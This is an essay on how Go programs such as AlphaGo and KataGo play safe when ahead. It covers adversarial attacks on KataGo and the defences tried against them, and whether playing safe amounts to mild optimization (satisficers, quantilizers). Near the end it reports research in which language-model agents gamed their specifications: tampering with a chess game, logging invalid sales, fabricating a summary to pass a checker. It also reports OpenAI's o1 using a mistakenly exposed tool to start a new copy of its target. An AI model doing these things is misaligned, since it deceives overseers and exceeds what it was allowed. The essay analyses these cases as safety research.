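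## How the play breaks down when the program is behind or misjudges its lead

A program that plays safe when ahead relies on its estimate of whether it is ahead. If the estimate is too high, it protects a lead it doesn't have and may correct the estimate too late to recover. The best-known example is AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol, in the fourth game of their match, on 13 March 2016.

### Move 78

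AlphaGo had won the first three games and played Black in the fourth. Lee took territory in the corners and along the edges, let AlphaGo build up influence in the centre, and then invaded it. Commentators thought he wanted an all-or-nothing fight because AlphaGo was good at collecting small advantages. Such a fight is the right kind of gamble for a weaker player. By move 76 the commentators had begun to think his plan had failed.

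Lee's move 78 was a wedge between Black's stones in the centre. The Chinese champion Gu Li said he had not foreseen it at all. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a thread yamiyodare started on the Life in 19x19 forum after the match, a member mentions that AlphaGo gave the move about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. If the other moves looked just as good, AlphaGo would have tried it in only about 10 of every 100,000 simulations.

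This explains why AlphaGo didn't anticipate the move, but not why it answered badly. At move 79, the mistaken reply, it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate fell sharply only at move 87. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, suspected a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which runs few simulations on lines that look unpromising and can miss one that works only if every move is exact. If the policy network also rated Lee's follow-up moves as unlikely, AlphaGo would not have found that they worked until he played them.

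AlphaGo then played a series of very bad moves from 87 to 101. The professional An Younggil called move 105 the final losing move, and AlphaGo resigned at move 180.

### Threats that don't work

Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* describes two of the bad moves, 87 and 161, as threats that Lee could easily refute. Such moves lose points or use up threats that might have been valuable later. A player who is behind should gamble, but on moves that have some chance of working against sensible replies, and these could work only if Lee ignored an obvious threat. AlphaGo's training doesn't justify them either, because its estimates assume an opponent like itself, which would have answered.

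The record of game 4 doesn't fit an explanation based on saturation near zero, where a program is so far behind that it can't tell a sensible move from a silly one. DeepMind had set AlphaGo to resign in this match when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%, and it played on for more than 90 moves after the collapse, so its estimate was probably above 20% for most of that time. On the S-shaped curve with $\beta = 1$, a program at 20% is only 1.4 points behind, and losing one more point lowers its chance to about 8%, a difference that a search can easily detect.

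Kierulf blames the averaging in Monte Carlo tree search. When the program considers a threat, the search finds the opponent's correct reply, but it also spends some simulations on replies that ignore the threat. Those simulations go very well for the program and raise the threat's average result.

For example, suppose a quiet move leaves the program with a 25% chance of winning. A threat leaves it with 22% if the opponent answers correctly and 90% if the opponent plays elsewhere. If 5% of the simulations go through the wrong replies, the average for the threat is

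$$0.95 \times 22\% + 0.05 \times 90\% = 25.4\%.$$

The program therefore plays the threat, the opponent answers, and its real chance of winning is 22%. The next threat can look attractive for the same reason. A longer search should eventually correct the mistake, because if only 1% of the simulations went through the wrong replies, the average would be 22.7% and the program would choose the quiet move. Kierulf gives no figures for how AlphaGo's simulations were divided.

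The horizon effect, a problem long known in computer chess, could produce the same moves. A program that searches a limited number of moves ahead may choose a line that delays a loss until it lies beyond the search. Each threat and its answer add two moves before the collapse, and AlphaGo's value network then evaluates a position in which the collapse hasn't happened yet. The network had already misjudged such positions at move 79.

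The visit counts for Lee's replies could show whether averaging or the horizon effect was the cause. If it was averaging, a noticeable share of simulations went to replies that ignored the threat. If it was the horizon effect, nearly all of them went to the correct reply, but the program still overrated its chances in the positions that followed.

Kierulf proposes two remedies. One is to give the losing program imaginary komi, as his program SmartGo does. The program then plays sensible moves, loses by a few points, and can still win if the opponent slips. This wouldn't work well for AlphaGo, whose value network was trained for only one komi, and SAI won far fewer games as Black when it played this way from behind. The other remedy is to judge a threat by the opponent's best reply instead of an average over replies. Kierulf argues that the opponent either answers the threat or doesn't, so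 the search should not treat the answer as a statistical unknown.

### Points as insurance

Game 4 also suggests why slack moves can be risky for a program that is ahead. If it has misjudged a whole area of the board, spare points elsewhere might save it. In the same forum thread, yamiyodare had suggested training several value networks with different komi, so that AlphaGo could distinguish between moves that all seemed certain to win. Another member asked why it needed to win by more. Bill Spight, a regular contributor, replied that a later error might be larger than the reduced margin. Robert Jasiek added that AlphaGo's simulated reading "has holes", so it should keep its points in case it misreads, as at move 79.

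A forum member called uPWarrior turned this into a rule, in a part of the thread where Spight and Novack were also arguing about probability and points. Let $\hat p(a)$ be the estimated win probability after move $a$ and $\hat m(a)$ the estimated margin. The program should

$$\text{choose the largest } \hat m(a) \ \text{ among moves with } \ \hat p(a) \ge \hat p_{\max} - \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat p_{\max}$ is the best available win probability and $\varepsilon$ is a very small number, such as 0.01 percentage points. The program still makes protective slack moves whenever they gain more than $\varepsilon$, but it stops giving away points for nothing.

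Suppose move A has an estimated win probability of 99.900% and a 1.5-point lead, while move B has 99.895% and a 9.5-point lead. The rule picks B. Now suppose the estimates leave out a 1% chance that the program has misjudged a group and will lose 8 points as a result. Move A loses the game if the program has misjudged the group, so its true chance of winning is about 98.9%. Move B still wins by 1.5 points, so its chance stays near 99.9%. Choosing B therefore lowers the estimated win probability by 0.005 percentage points but raises the true one by about 1 percentage point.

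The insurance is worth buying as long as

$$\varepsilon < \delta \times P(m_A < k < m_B),$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of a hidden error, $k$ is what it would cost in points, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two margins. If the error is smaller than both margins, the program wins anyway. If it is larger than both, the extra points make no difference. uPWarrior thought the right $\varepsilon$ might be calculated from the program's uncertainty, but that requires knowing how often the program is wrong without noticing. The cost can also add up over a game. A program that gave up 0.01 percentage points on each of 100 moves could lose a full percentage point. KataGo's score bonus buys similar insurance at a higher price.

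mitsun, another member of the forum, replied to Spight that the chance of a later error is surely "part of the calculation of risk" that the program already makes. If the estimate is correct, this is right, because AlphaGo's win probability already allows for mistakes by both players. A player who knew the true chance of winning after every move would gain nothing from spare points.

Spight answered that the estimate has its own error. Self-play can't reveal every such error. If neither copy of a program notices that a group can be captured, neither captures it, and the network learns from the finished game that the group was safe. Spight suggested comparing programs' estimates with the results of professional games, and he had the impression that programs underestimate the winner's chances late in the game. That would be a useful test, but a program could be right on average and still badly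 wrong in a few kinds of position.

Kirby raised a different objection in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* (2016), arguing that a program can protect itself against its own misreading by simplifying the game, even if it loses points. Fewer complications leave fewer chances for a move like Lee's. But the program chooses what to simplify using the same network that may be wrong. Spight pointed to the fifth game, in which AlphaGo lost a few points on the right side early on. Settling that area reduced the uncertainty, but because AlphaGo had misread it, this also reduced its chances of winning.

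David Wu, writing as lightvector, thought both sides were largely right. Strong programs do give up points they haven't proved they can spare, and Zen and other programs had lost games this way when they played at a strong amateur level. They overestimated their position in one part of the board, which didn't matter until they had given away enough points elsewhere. Uberdude added a more recent example from Zen's game against the professional Park Junghwan. Zen was ahead by about the value of komi, lost part of that lead, perhaps through slack moves, and then misjudged the status of some stones. Confusion over the rules made matters worse.

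But Wu also noted that slack never loses a game by itself. The program must also have misjudged how many points it could spare, and correcting that mistake would have saved the game too. Since better evaluation improves play everywhere, he thought programmers were right to work on it first. This is a good reason to put evaluation first, but it doesn't show that spare points are worthless to a program whose evaluation still has errors. Later attacks on KataGo showed how large those errors can be.

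### Attacks on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker learned only from its own moves in many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

The most effective attacker leads KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a level the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games with a million simulations per move, and 72% with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

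The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. One of the researchers, a strong human player, learned the method from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo badly overestimated its chance of winning in these games. Its estimate was above 99% for most of a typical game and often collapsed just one move before the ring was captured. The attacker's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident. AlphaGo also overestimated its chance of winning at move 79, but its estimate was only about 70% and fell eight moves later.

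This differs from the failure that critics of slack moves had in mind, because KataGo also values points. The human attacker beat the bot even after giving it nine handicap stones, with which a professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. Extra points can make up for misjudging a boundary or a small group, but a ring of stones can be worth more than any reasonable lead.

### How the defences fared

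KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. First, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, each learning to beat the other's latest version. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolution might be why programs misjudge large rings.

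| Defence | New attacker | Visits per move for the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
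| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences made attacks harder, but none stopped them. The attacker from the last of the nine rounds needed about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defender. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5%, but it did poorly once the defender searched more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the first attacker in the table won only 27% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

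KataGo's mistake in the gift attack resembles a slack move. It needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so a dead enemy group comes back to life. Tseng and colleagues found this strange because KataGo's network receives the list of moves that the rule forbids. A commenter on the *Beyond the Board* post suspected the horizon effect, with the collapse pushed so far ahead that the network does not detect it.

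The researchers found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in all its own games but fails on rings. Both teams suggest training against varied opponents or using the equilibrium methods of poker programs.

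Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, it reduced the attack's probability of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the attack in recorded games is fixed, and every defence in the table had also done well against old attacks, so a new attacker would be a much harder test.

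KataGo has since added support for transformer networks, but the latest published test with newly trained attackers appears to be on its May 2024 network, so it is unknown whether its 2025 and 2026 networks are any safer. Strength in ordinary play is a poor guide to how well an agent resists such attackers. In a card game called Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although this test was run only once per defence. KataGo can also lose in ordinary play. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap.

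### Caution about the estimate itself

AlphaGo avoids only the dangers that its networks and search represent, and otherwise plays as boldly as its estimated chance of winning allows. When that estimate is 99%, it has almost nothing left to protect against, so the more it overestimates its chances, the less reason it has to be careful.

Caution about the model has to come from something other than its own estimate. When playing safe, Spight preferred to minimize the largest error he might be making, which he found easier to do in points than in probabilities. The $\varepsilon$ rule is a crude version of this, since it gives up a little estimated chance of winning for points that are useless according to the estimate. Like any reserve, these points help only if the error is smaller than the reserve.

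A fixed rule can protect against larger errors that are already known. Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues had trained an attacker that won 99.9% of its games against KataGo, playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early and losing on the count. They then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, whatever its network estimated. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, as it still won about 46% of its games against the version without it. They found the ring attack by training a new attacker against KataGo with this rule in place.

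## Whether playing safe is mild optimization

AlphaGo's quiet endgames don't obviously involve mild optimization, in which an agent stops once it has enough. Such an agent would be safer than one that never stops, and AlphaGo can look like one because it takes a win by half a point and leaves the rest of the board alone. But it makes protective moves because they raise its chance of winning, and it ignores points because its objective gives them no value.

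### One pink car

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives an example from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which someone asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink. If the AI optimizes mildly, it paints the car and stops. If it optimizes fully, it keeps going as long as anything it could do would raise its score, even in "the twentieth decimal place". Mildness describes how hard an agent searches for something better, whatever its goal, so an agent can have a modest goal and still pursue it without limit.

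Low impact is a separate property from mild optimization. Suppose the AI has to paint the car while changing as little else in the world as possible. A full optimizer would try to reduce its side effects to zero. It might, for instance, keep the neighbours from seeing the car, because their surprise would be a side effect. If the designers made a small mistake in how they measure impact, such a thorough search would probably find it. A mild optimizer would only reduce side effects to a reasonable level, so it would be less likely to exploit a flaw in the measure. Arbital recommends combining both properties with a small and clearly achievable goal.

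### A goal with a ceiling

AlphaGo's goal is bounded, since nothing scores higher than a win. An AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise also has a bounded goal. Arbital argues from five premises that this AI might not stop after painting one car, even though a second pink car adds no utility.

1. The AI picks the option with the highest expected utility. When utility is either 1 or 0, that is the option with the highest probability of success.
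2. The AI is never completely certain of success. The paint could peel, or a faulty camera could show a white car as pink.
3. A probability of 0.9999 ranks above 0.999, although both are close to the ceiling.
4. Some further step always raises the probability a little, such as painting a spare car, adding another camera or posting a guard.
5. Energy and materials have no value to the AI except as a means to its goal.

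If all five are true, the AI will use up every resource it can reach. The ceiling limits how good an outcome can be, but the AI chooses between gambles, and it can always use more resources to get a slightly better one.

AlphaGo satisfies the first three premises, because its value is a win probability on a different scale and its search ranks 99.9% above 99%. It also satisfies the fifth, because points are only a means of winning. In a protective slack move it gives up points for certainty, just as the AI with the car would use energy. The fourth premise is false in Go. The program can choose only legal moves, none of which brings in resources from outside the board, and the game ends, so once every reasonable move wins, it cannot make winning more certain.

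Saturation puts a practical limit on the third premise. An agent that compares its options by running simulated trials, each of which succeeds or fails, needs about 5,400 trials of each option before the gap between success rates of 0.999 and 0.9999 is twice the standard error. For the gap between 0.9999 and 0.99999, it needs about 54,000. An agent with limited computing power will therefore reach a point where it can't rank its options, as a Go program does in a won endgame. But this is a weak safeguard, because the limit moves as computers get faster, and an agent with spare resources could run more trials.

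The fifth premise is the easiest for a designer to change. KataGo's score bonus gives points a value of their own, and a penalty for using energy or time would work the same way. Linda Linsefors proposed a time penalty in a 2019 post listed in the *Mild Optimization* index on the forum LessWrong. Even with its bonus, though, KataGo still searches as hard as it can for the best combination of wins and points. An AI penalized for using energy would stop at some point, but it would also gain from any trick that made its energy use look smaller.

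### Good enough

A satisficer accepts any option above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the AI could paint the car once, estimate that the job is at least 95% likely to have worked, and stop. The rule permits mild behaviour but doesn't require it, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success is also above 0.95. If the satisficer finds the extreme plan first, it can accept that plan without looking for a gentler one.

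A satisficer could also build a maximizer to do the job. The rule allows this because it is a very good way to reach 0.95. Stuart Armstrong put this problem in the title of a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. In Arbital's terms, satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer that examines its own way of choosing will find it acceptable, but it will find others acceptable too, so it may not remain a satisficer if it can rewrite its code or build a successor.

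Agents that can't rewrite themselves have a smaller version of the problem. Many steps in a plan involve choosing among options, and taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one. Even a thermostat holds one part of the world at a set temperature, and an agent that sets up enough such devices is applying a lot of optimization without building a maximizer.

AlphaGo isn't a satisficer. A satisficing Go program with a threshold of 0.95 could play a move that wins 95% of the time even when another wins 99%, while AlphaGo would choose the move that wins 99%. In a close game where the best move wins 52% of the time, AlphaGo would play that move, but the satisficer's rule wouldn't specify what to do because no move meets its threshold.

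### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise rule called quantilization in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a way to formalize satisficing.

A quantilizer uses a base distribution $\gamma$ that gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their probabilities under $\gamma$ add up to a fraction $q$. It then picks one of these at random, choosing each action $a$ with probability $\gamma(a)/q$.

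Now suppose that every action also has a cost $c(a) \ge 0$, which the designers may have forgotten to include in the goal. The quantilizer's average cost is

$$\sum_{a \in \text{top}} \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\, c(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q} \sum_{\text{all } a} \gamma(a)\, c(a).$$

The inequality holds because the sum on the right contains every term from the left, and the additional terms can't be negative. On average, the quantilizer is at most 10 times as costly as someone who acts according to $\gamma$ when $q = 0.1$, and at most 100 times as costly when $q = 0.01$. The bound applies to any cost, including one that nobody has thought of.

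Taylor also proved that no other rule with this kind of guarantee does better. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains that if no action may become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $\gamma$, quantilizing gives the highest expected utility. At $q = 1$ the agent imitates $\gamma$. As $q$ shrinks towards 0, the agent turns into a maximizer and the guarantee disappears.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking an apple from a large heap in which one apple is rotten. A random pick is probably fine, but a picker who optimizes as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad ones. Suppose 1,000 actions are equally likely under $\gamma$, and one of them does 100 units of damage but scores highest because of an error in the goal. Acting according to $\gamma$ does 0.1 units of damage on average, a 0.1-quantilizer does 1, and a maximizer always does 100.

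All of this depends on a base distribution that people can trust, and *Embedded Agency* asks where one would come from. In Go, an obvious candidate is AlphaGo's first policy network, which learned to predict the moves of strong human players.

### Twenty moves

In a Go position with 20 legal moves, all equally likely under $\gamma$, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ plays each of the top two moves half the time. A maximizer always plays the better of the two.

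| Position | Best move wins | Second-best move wins | Maximizer's chance | Quantilizer's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 97% | 96% | 97% | 96.5% |
| Close | 52% | 40% | 52% | 46% |

When the program is ahead, it is hard to tell which of the two rules it is using. The quantilizer and the maximizer play the same move half the time, and otherwise their moves differ by one percentage point in the chance of winning, which could easily be smaller than the error in the estimates. If the second-best move also loses some points, a commentator would see the same kind of soft move from either program. In the close position, half the time the quantilizer plays a move that is 12 percentage points worse, which an observer would soon notice.

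Mild and full optimization are therefore hard to tell apart when the top options are almost equally good, as they often are for a player who is ahead in Go. AlphaGo's close games can show which kind of optimizer it is, but its won endgames can't. In close games, its search aims for the highest win probability it can find.

Saturation strengthens the resemblance. When AlphaGo can't rank the leading moves by value, it tends to play the one its policy network rated most probable, so its choice comes from a distribution over moves, like a quantilizer's. But once one move looks clearly better, AlphaGo plays it, while the quantilizer keeps drawing from its top tenth.

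A quantilizer also rarely plays surprising moves, including brilliant ones. AlphaGo gave Lee Sedol's move 78 in their fourth game a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer with AlphaGo's network as its base distribution would have played the move at most once in 1,000 tries, however highly it rated the result.

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, if a Go player quantilizes each of its 75 moves separately with $q = 0.1$, some sequences of moves can become $10^{75}$ times as likely as they are under $\gamma$, which makes the cost bound useless. Quantilizing over whole plans would keep the factor at 10, but no program can list every plan for a game of Go. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests that a planner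 could draw a plan one step at a time, with each step depending on the earlier ones, and still sample from the right distribution over whole plans.

It is less clear whether quantilizers avoid building maximizers. MIRI argues that they can, because a quantilizer is unlikely to build one if its base distribution treats doing so as bizarre. Gillen writes that quantilizers aren't always reflectively stable and may build a maximizer. Both claims are consistent with the bound. If $\gamma$ assigns building a maximizer a probability of one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does it with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. That risk is small for one decision, but over 10,000 such decisions it could reach almost 10%.

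### What AlphaGo's thin leads might mean

The professionals who analysed the first two games between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol thought Lee had been doing well until the games turned against him. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, suspected instead that Lee's chances had been slipping away slowly while the board still looked balanced to humans. He took this as an illustration of extreme optimization. Human players usually build a visible lead on the way to a win, so people had thought of the lead as part of trying to win. But DeepMind hadn't made territory part of the goal, and the moves most likely to win turned out not to produce much of it.

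Yudkowsky calls this edge instantiation. The best solution to a problem often lies at the edge of what is possible, and it may lack features that people expect any solution to have. In Go the missing feature was only a comfortable lead, but a more powerful system's solution could lack something that people care about and forgot to ask for.

He wrote the post after the second game. According to a note at the top, AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game at least partly invalidated it, since the close games might have been a quirk of the Monte Carlo algorithm rather than a sign of play beyond human understanding. He expected stronger programs to settle the question within a few years.

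Those programs only partly support Yudkowsky's reading. In the SAI experiments, networks playing only to win gave up many points against a weak opponent that they could have kept at no risk, so losing those points did not make the win more certain. Against an equal opponent, some of the lost points probably did make the win safer, as his reading requires. KataGo shows that a program can play for points as well as wins and still be very strong.

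His argument also fits the middle of a game better than the end, because he was describing a lead that humans couldn't see. In the half-point game at Wuzhen, Michael Redmond saw AlphaGo's lead fairly early, and then the lead shrank. Giving away points that everyone can see doesn't require hidden understanding of the position.

Yudkowsky also wrote that if a human thinks move X is best and AlphaGo plays Y, we should conclude that the human has misjudged one of the moves. This is a sensible starting point for win probability, but it doesn't carry over to points, since anyone can predict that a program with a saturated win estimate will sometimes waste them. Even for win probability it has exceptions. The amateur who beat KataGo by surrounding a ring of its stones could see that the ring was in danger when KataGo's estimate of its winning chances was still above 99%.

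### Stockfish and its pawns

Other people have found the same endgames reassuring, because they seem to show that a very strong optimizer can leave something for its opponent. The two views conflicted in 2024, after Yudkowsky published *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He disputed the claim that a superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. As one example, he wrote that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, fights for every pawn. He said a programmer could make a version that lets the opponent have a pawn or two when it is sure of winning, but this version is "not simpler to build".

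Several readers doubted that. One pointed to HexHex, an AlphaGo-like program for the board game Hex, which was trained to maximize its chance of winning and doesn't take the quickest route to victory in a won game. Its developers had tried to penalize long wins, but this either had no effect or weakened the program. Another reader cited Redmond's observation that AlphaGo wastes points in won endgames. Neither program was designed to be easygoing, and the developers would have had to add something to remove the behaviour, as the Leela Chess Zero team did with its prediction of how many moves are left.

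A reader who defended Yudkowsky sketched an easygoing Stockfish that gives up a pawn if its evaluation is above +20 and would stay above +15 afterward. The reader thought this rule would work but would make the program more complicated, and that it would last only because Stockfish can't improve itself.

The sketch also suggests why Stockfish behaves differently from AlphaGo. A chess position at +15 is already won, but Stockfish's evaluation still ranks +20 above it. AlphaGo's evaluation stops rising once a win is certain. Whether a program keeps trying to increase its lead in a won game therefore depends on what it maximizes, and programs of both kinds can be extremely strong. Yudkowsky's example shows how an agent behaves when more is always better, but not that every strong agent is like that.

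Some of the exchange was about literal pawns. One reader wrote that anyone who just wants to capture a few of Stockfish's pawns can easily do it, and linked to games in which he had taken five and six. A critic replied that such a player throws away the game to get them and, having lost, can't pursue any other aim in it. Someone else pointed out that the reader finished the six-pawn game with three pawns to Stockfish's two, so Stockfish had hardly given its pawns away.

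AlphaGo does leave its opponent some points, but only those that don't affect its own chance of winning, so the opponent loses by less. If the opponent needed those points for a purpose of its own, it could keep them as long as they made no difference to the result. So for Earth, a lot depends on whether a superintelligent AI would treat sunlight like spare points or like win probability. Yudkowsky thinks an AI whose goals came out of training in a messy form would probably always have some use for a little more energy. AlphaGo's games can't settle whether he is right, because DeepMind chose AlphaGo's goal and knew what it was.

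### An action outside the rules

In all these games, the program can only make legal moves. Now suppose that the program in the example with 20 moves can also tamper with the game, which wins for certain. The base distribution $\gamma$ gives tampering a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among the legal moves. Suppose also that no legal move outside the top two wins more than 90% of the time when the program is ahead.

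| Agent | Ahead (best moves win 97% and 96%) | Close (best moves win 52% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Always tampers | Always tampers |
| Satisficer with a 95% threshold | May tamper or play either of the two moves | Can only tamper |
| 0.1-quantilizer | Tampers 1% of the time | Tampers 1% of the time |

The maximizer seemed cautious when it could choose only among legal moves, but it will tamper to raise its chance of winning by three percentage points. The satisficer is worse in a close game than in a won one, because in a close game it can reach a 95% chance of winning only by tampering. A threshold that sounds modest can require extreme measures if ordinary ones fall short. In either position, the quantilizer tampers with ten times the probability that $\gamma$ assigns to tampering, so its safety depends entirely on that probability being small.

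Saturation would help the maximizer behave in some positions. If its best legal move already won 99.99% of the time, it might not detect the small gain from tampering, and its policy network would probably steer it towards an ordinary move. Only this part of the reassuring view holds in a wider setting. Saturation offers no protection when the maximizer is behind, which is when tampering would most improve its chance of winning.

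Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported something similar in 2025. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues told language-model agents to beat a chess engine, and some of the agents tampered with the game. Specification gaming means scoring well in a way the designers or users didn't intend. Chess engines are usually much stronger than language models, so these agents were probably closer to the right-hand column of the table than the left.

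Yudkowsky's 2024 essay describes a related case from OpenAI's report on its model o1. In a security test, the software the model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a management tool that the testers had left exposed by mistake and used it to start a new copy of the software that output the answer. Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems produces this kind of persistence because it rewards a model for noticing that one approach has failed and trying another.

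### Quotas and missing files

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that a single toy chess setting is limited evidence. They built eight other settings and tested models from several companies on them. None is a game, but some have the same structure as the satisficer's close position.

In one setting, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter. The valid sales fall short of its quota, so it can reach the quota only by logging an invalid one, such as a colleague's sale. This setting had one of the three highest average rates of gaming. When the researchers told the models not to use this trick, the rate dropped almost to zero.

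In another, the model has to complete several tasks, but the file that describes one of them is empty. A script checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and then made up a summary of an article it had never seen. When the researchers told the models to skip any task they couldn't solve, which let them settle for less than a full score, gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, at 7%. A similar option worked less well in coding problems where one of the tests expects a wrong answer.

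Reinforcement learning seems to make gaming more common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, where the second model in each pair was the first after reasoning training with reinforcement learning. The rate of gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. On average it rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. The training data included many coding problems, so the models may have learned some of these habits directly.

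More reasoning also led to more gaming, but the effect was weak. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. However, each model gamed less with extra reasoning in at least one setting.

These results don't show that the models are maximizers. A pure score maximizer would game the task whenever it saw the chance, and the models often didn't. The researchers can't tell how much of the gaming comes from specific exploits that training rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning. The newest models they tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the rates may differ for more recent ones. But the models did go outside the intended task when it kept them from getting a full score, which a Go program can't do.

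### Deciding how hard to optimize

Gillen suggests letting an agent optimize harder the more reliable its goal is. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated, and this matters more the harder it searches. He therefore starts from a bound on the estimate's average error in ordinary situations and works out how far the agent can safely depart from ordinary behaviour. The best rule is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also avoids the very highest-rated options, where the estimate is too noisy.

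Such bounds can be very loose. Gillen mentions an upper bound of about 16% on the error of a program that reads handwritten digits, when the actual error is around 1.8%. An agent that relied on such a loose bound would restrict itself far more than it needed to, and he concedes that developers would be tempted to get around the restriction.

A system can also be accurate on average and still make large errors in rare situations. KataGo judged ordinary positions very well but badly misjudged the rings, which hardly ever came up until someone trained an opponent to create them. Gillen acknowledges that these bounds provide little information about situations that never occur in the training data.

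Two of the newest posts on the idea in LessWrong's index, both from late 2023, are Clément Dumas and Jobst Heitzig's *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* and Heitzig's plan for a project on AI "that satisfies without overdoing it".

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more sceptical. It describes the intuition behind mild optimization, that an agent needs more optimization to find an exploit than to find the intended behaviour. The weak effect of reasoning effort on gaming gives this some support. But the report expects a significant loss of performance, because the limit also restricts harmless planning, and it doesn't expect the safety benefit to justify that loss.

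The report also discusses limiting how far ahead an agent's training looks. Myopic training ignores whatever happens after a short horizon, so it doesn't reward elaborate plans whose benefits come later. The report cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who combined short horizons with feedback from an overseer who approves or disapproves of each step and showed that this can prevent exploits that take several steps.

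AlphaGo's training was not myopic, since the result of a game changed how likely the program was to repeat moves it had made a hundred turns earlier. Training a Go program myopically would need someone to judge each move when it is played, and even the best human players are now much weaker than the programs.

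## What restraint costs against an unrestrained opponent

Google DeepMind's doubt about mild optimization concerns how much performance it sacrifices. An agent with no rivals may be able to give up some performance without much harm, but an agent that holds back may lose to a rival that doesn't. Go experiments give a rough measure of how much a player can hold back and still win.

### Caution by choice and restraint by rule

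AlphaGo plays a safe move only when no other move looks more likely to win, so this kind of caution doesn't lower its chance of winning if its estimates are right.

A rule that overrides the choice can cost wins. If $A$ is the set of legal moves, $R$ is the smaller set that the rule allows, and $p(a)$ is the win probability after move $a$, then

$$\max_{a \in R}\, p(a) \ \le\ \max_{a \in A}\, p(a).$$

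A restrained player matches an unrestrained one only if its rule allows one of the best moves. A quantilizer picks at random from the top options, so its chance of winning is the average of theirs, which can't exceed that of the best one. In the example with 20 legal moves, this lowered its chance of winning by half a percentage point when it was ahead and by six points in a close game.

An impact penalty, which lowers an action's score for its side effects, works more gently. The agent maximizes $p(a) - \kappa\, c(a)$, where $c(a)$ is the impact and $\kappa$ is the price of each unit of it. If $a^*$ is the move most likely to win and $b$ is the move the penalized agent chooses, then $b$ must score at least as well as $a^*$ after the penalty, so

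$$p(a^*) - p(b) \ \le\ \kappa\,[\,c(a^*) - c(b)\,].$$

For example, a Go program might score each move by its chance of winning, minus half a percentage point for each stone it captures. A move that captures six stones and wins 97% of the time scores 94, while a quieter move that captures one stone and wins 95% of the time scores 94.5. The program plays the quieter move and gives up two percentage points, which is within the formula's limit of 2.5. It may take similar losses on many other moves in the same game.

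### Giving away two points

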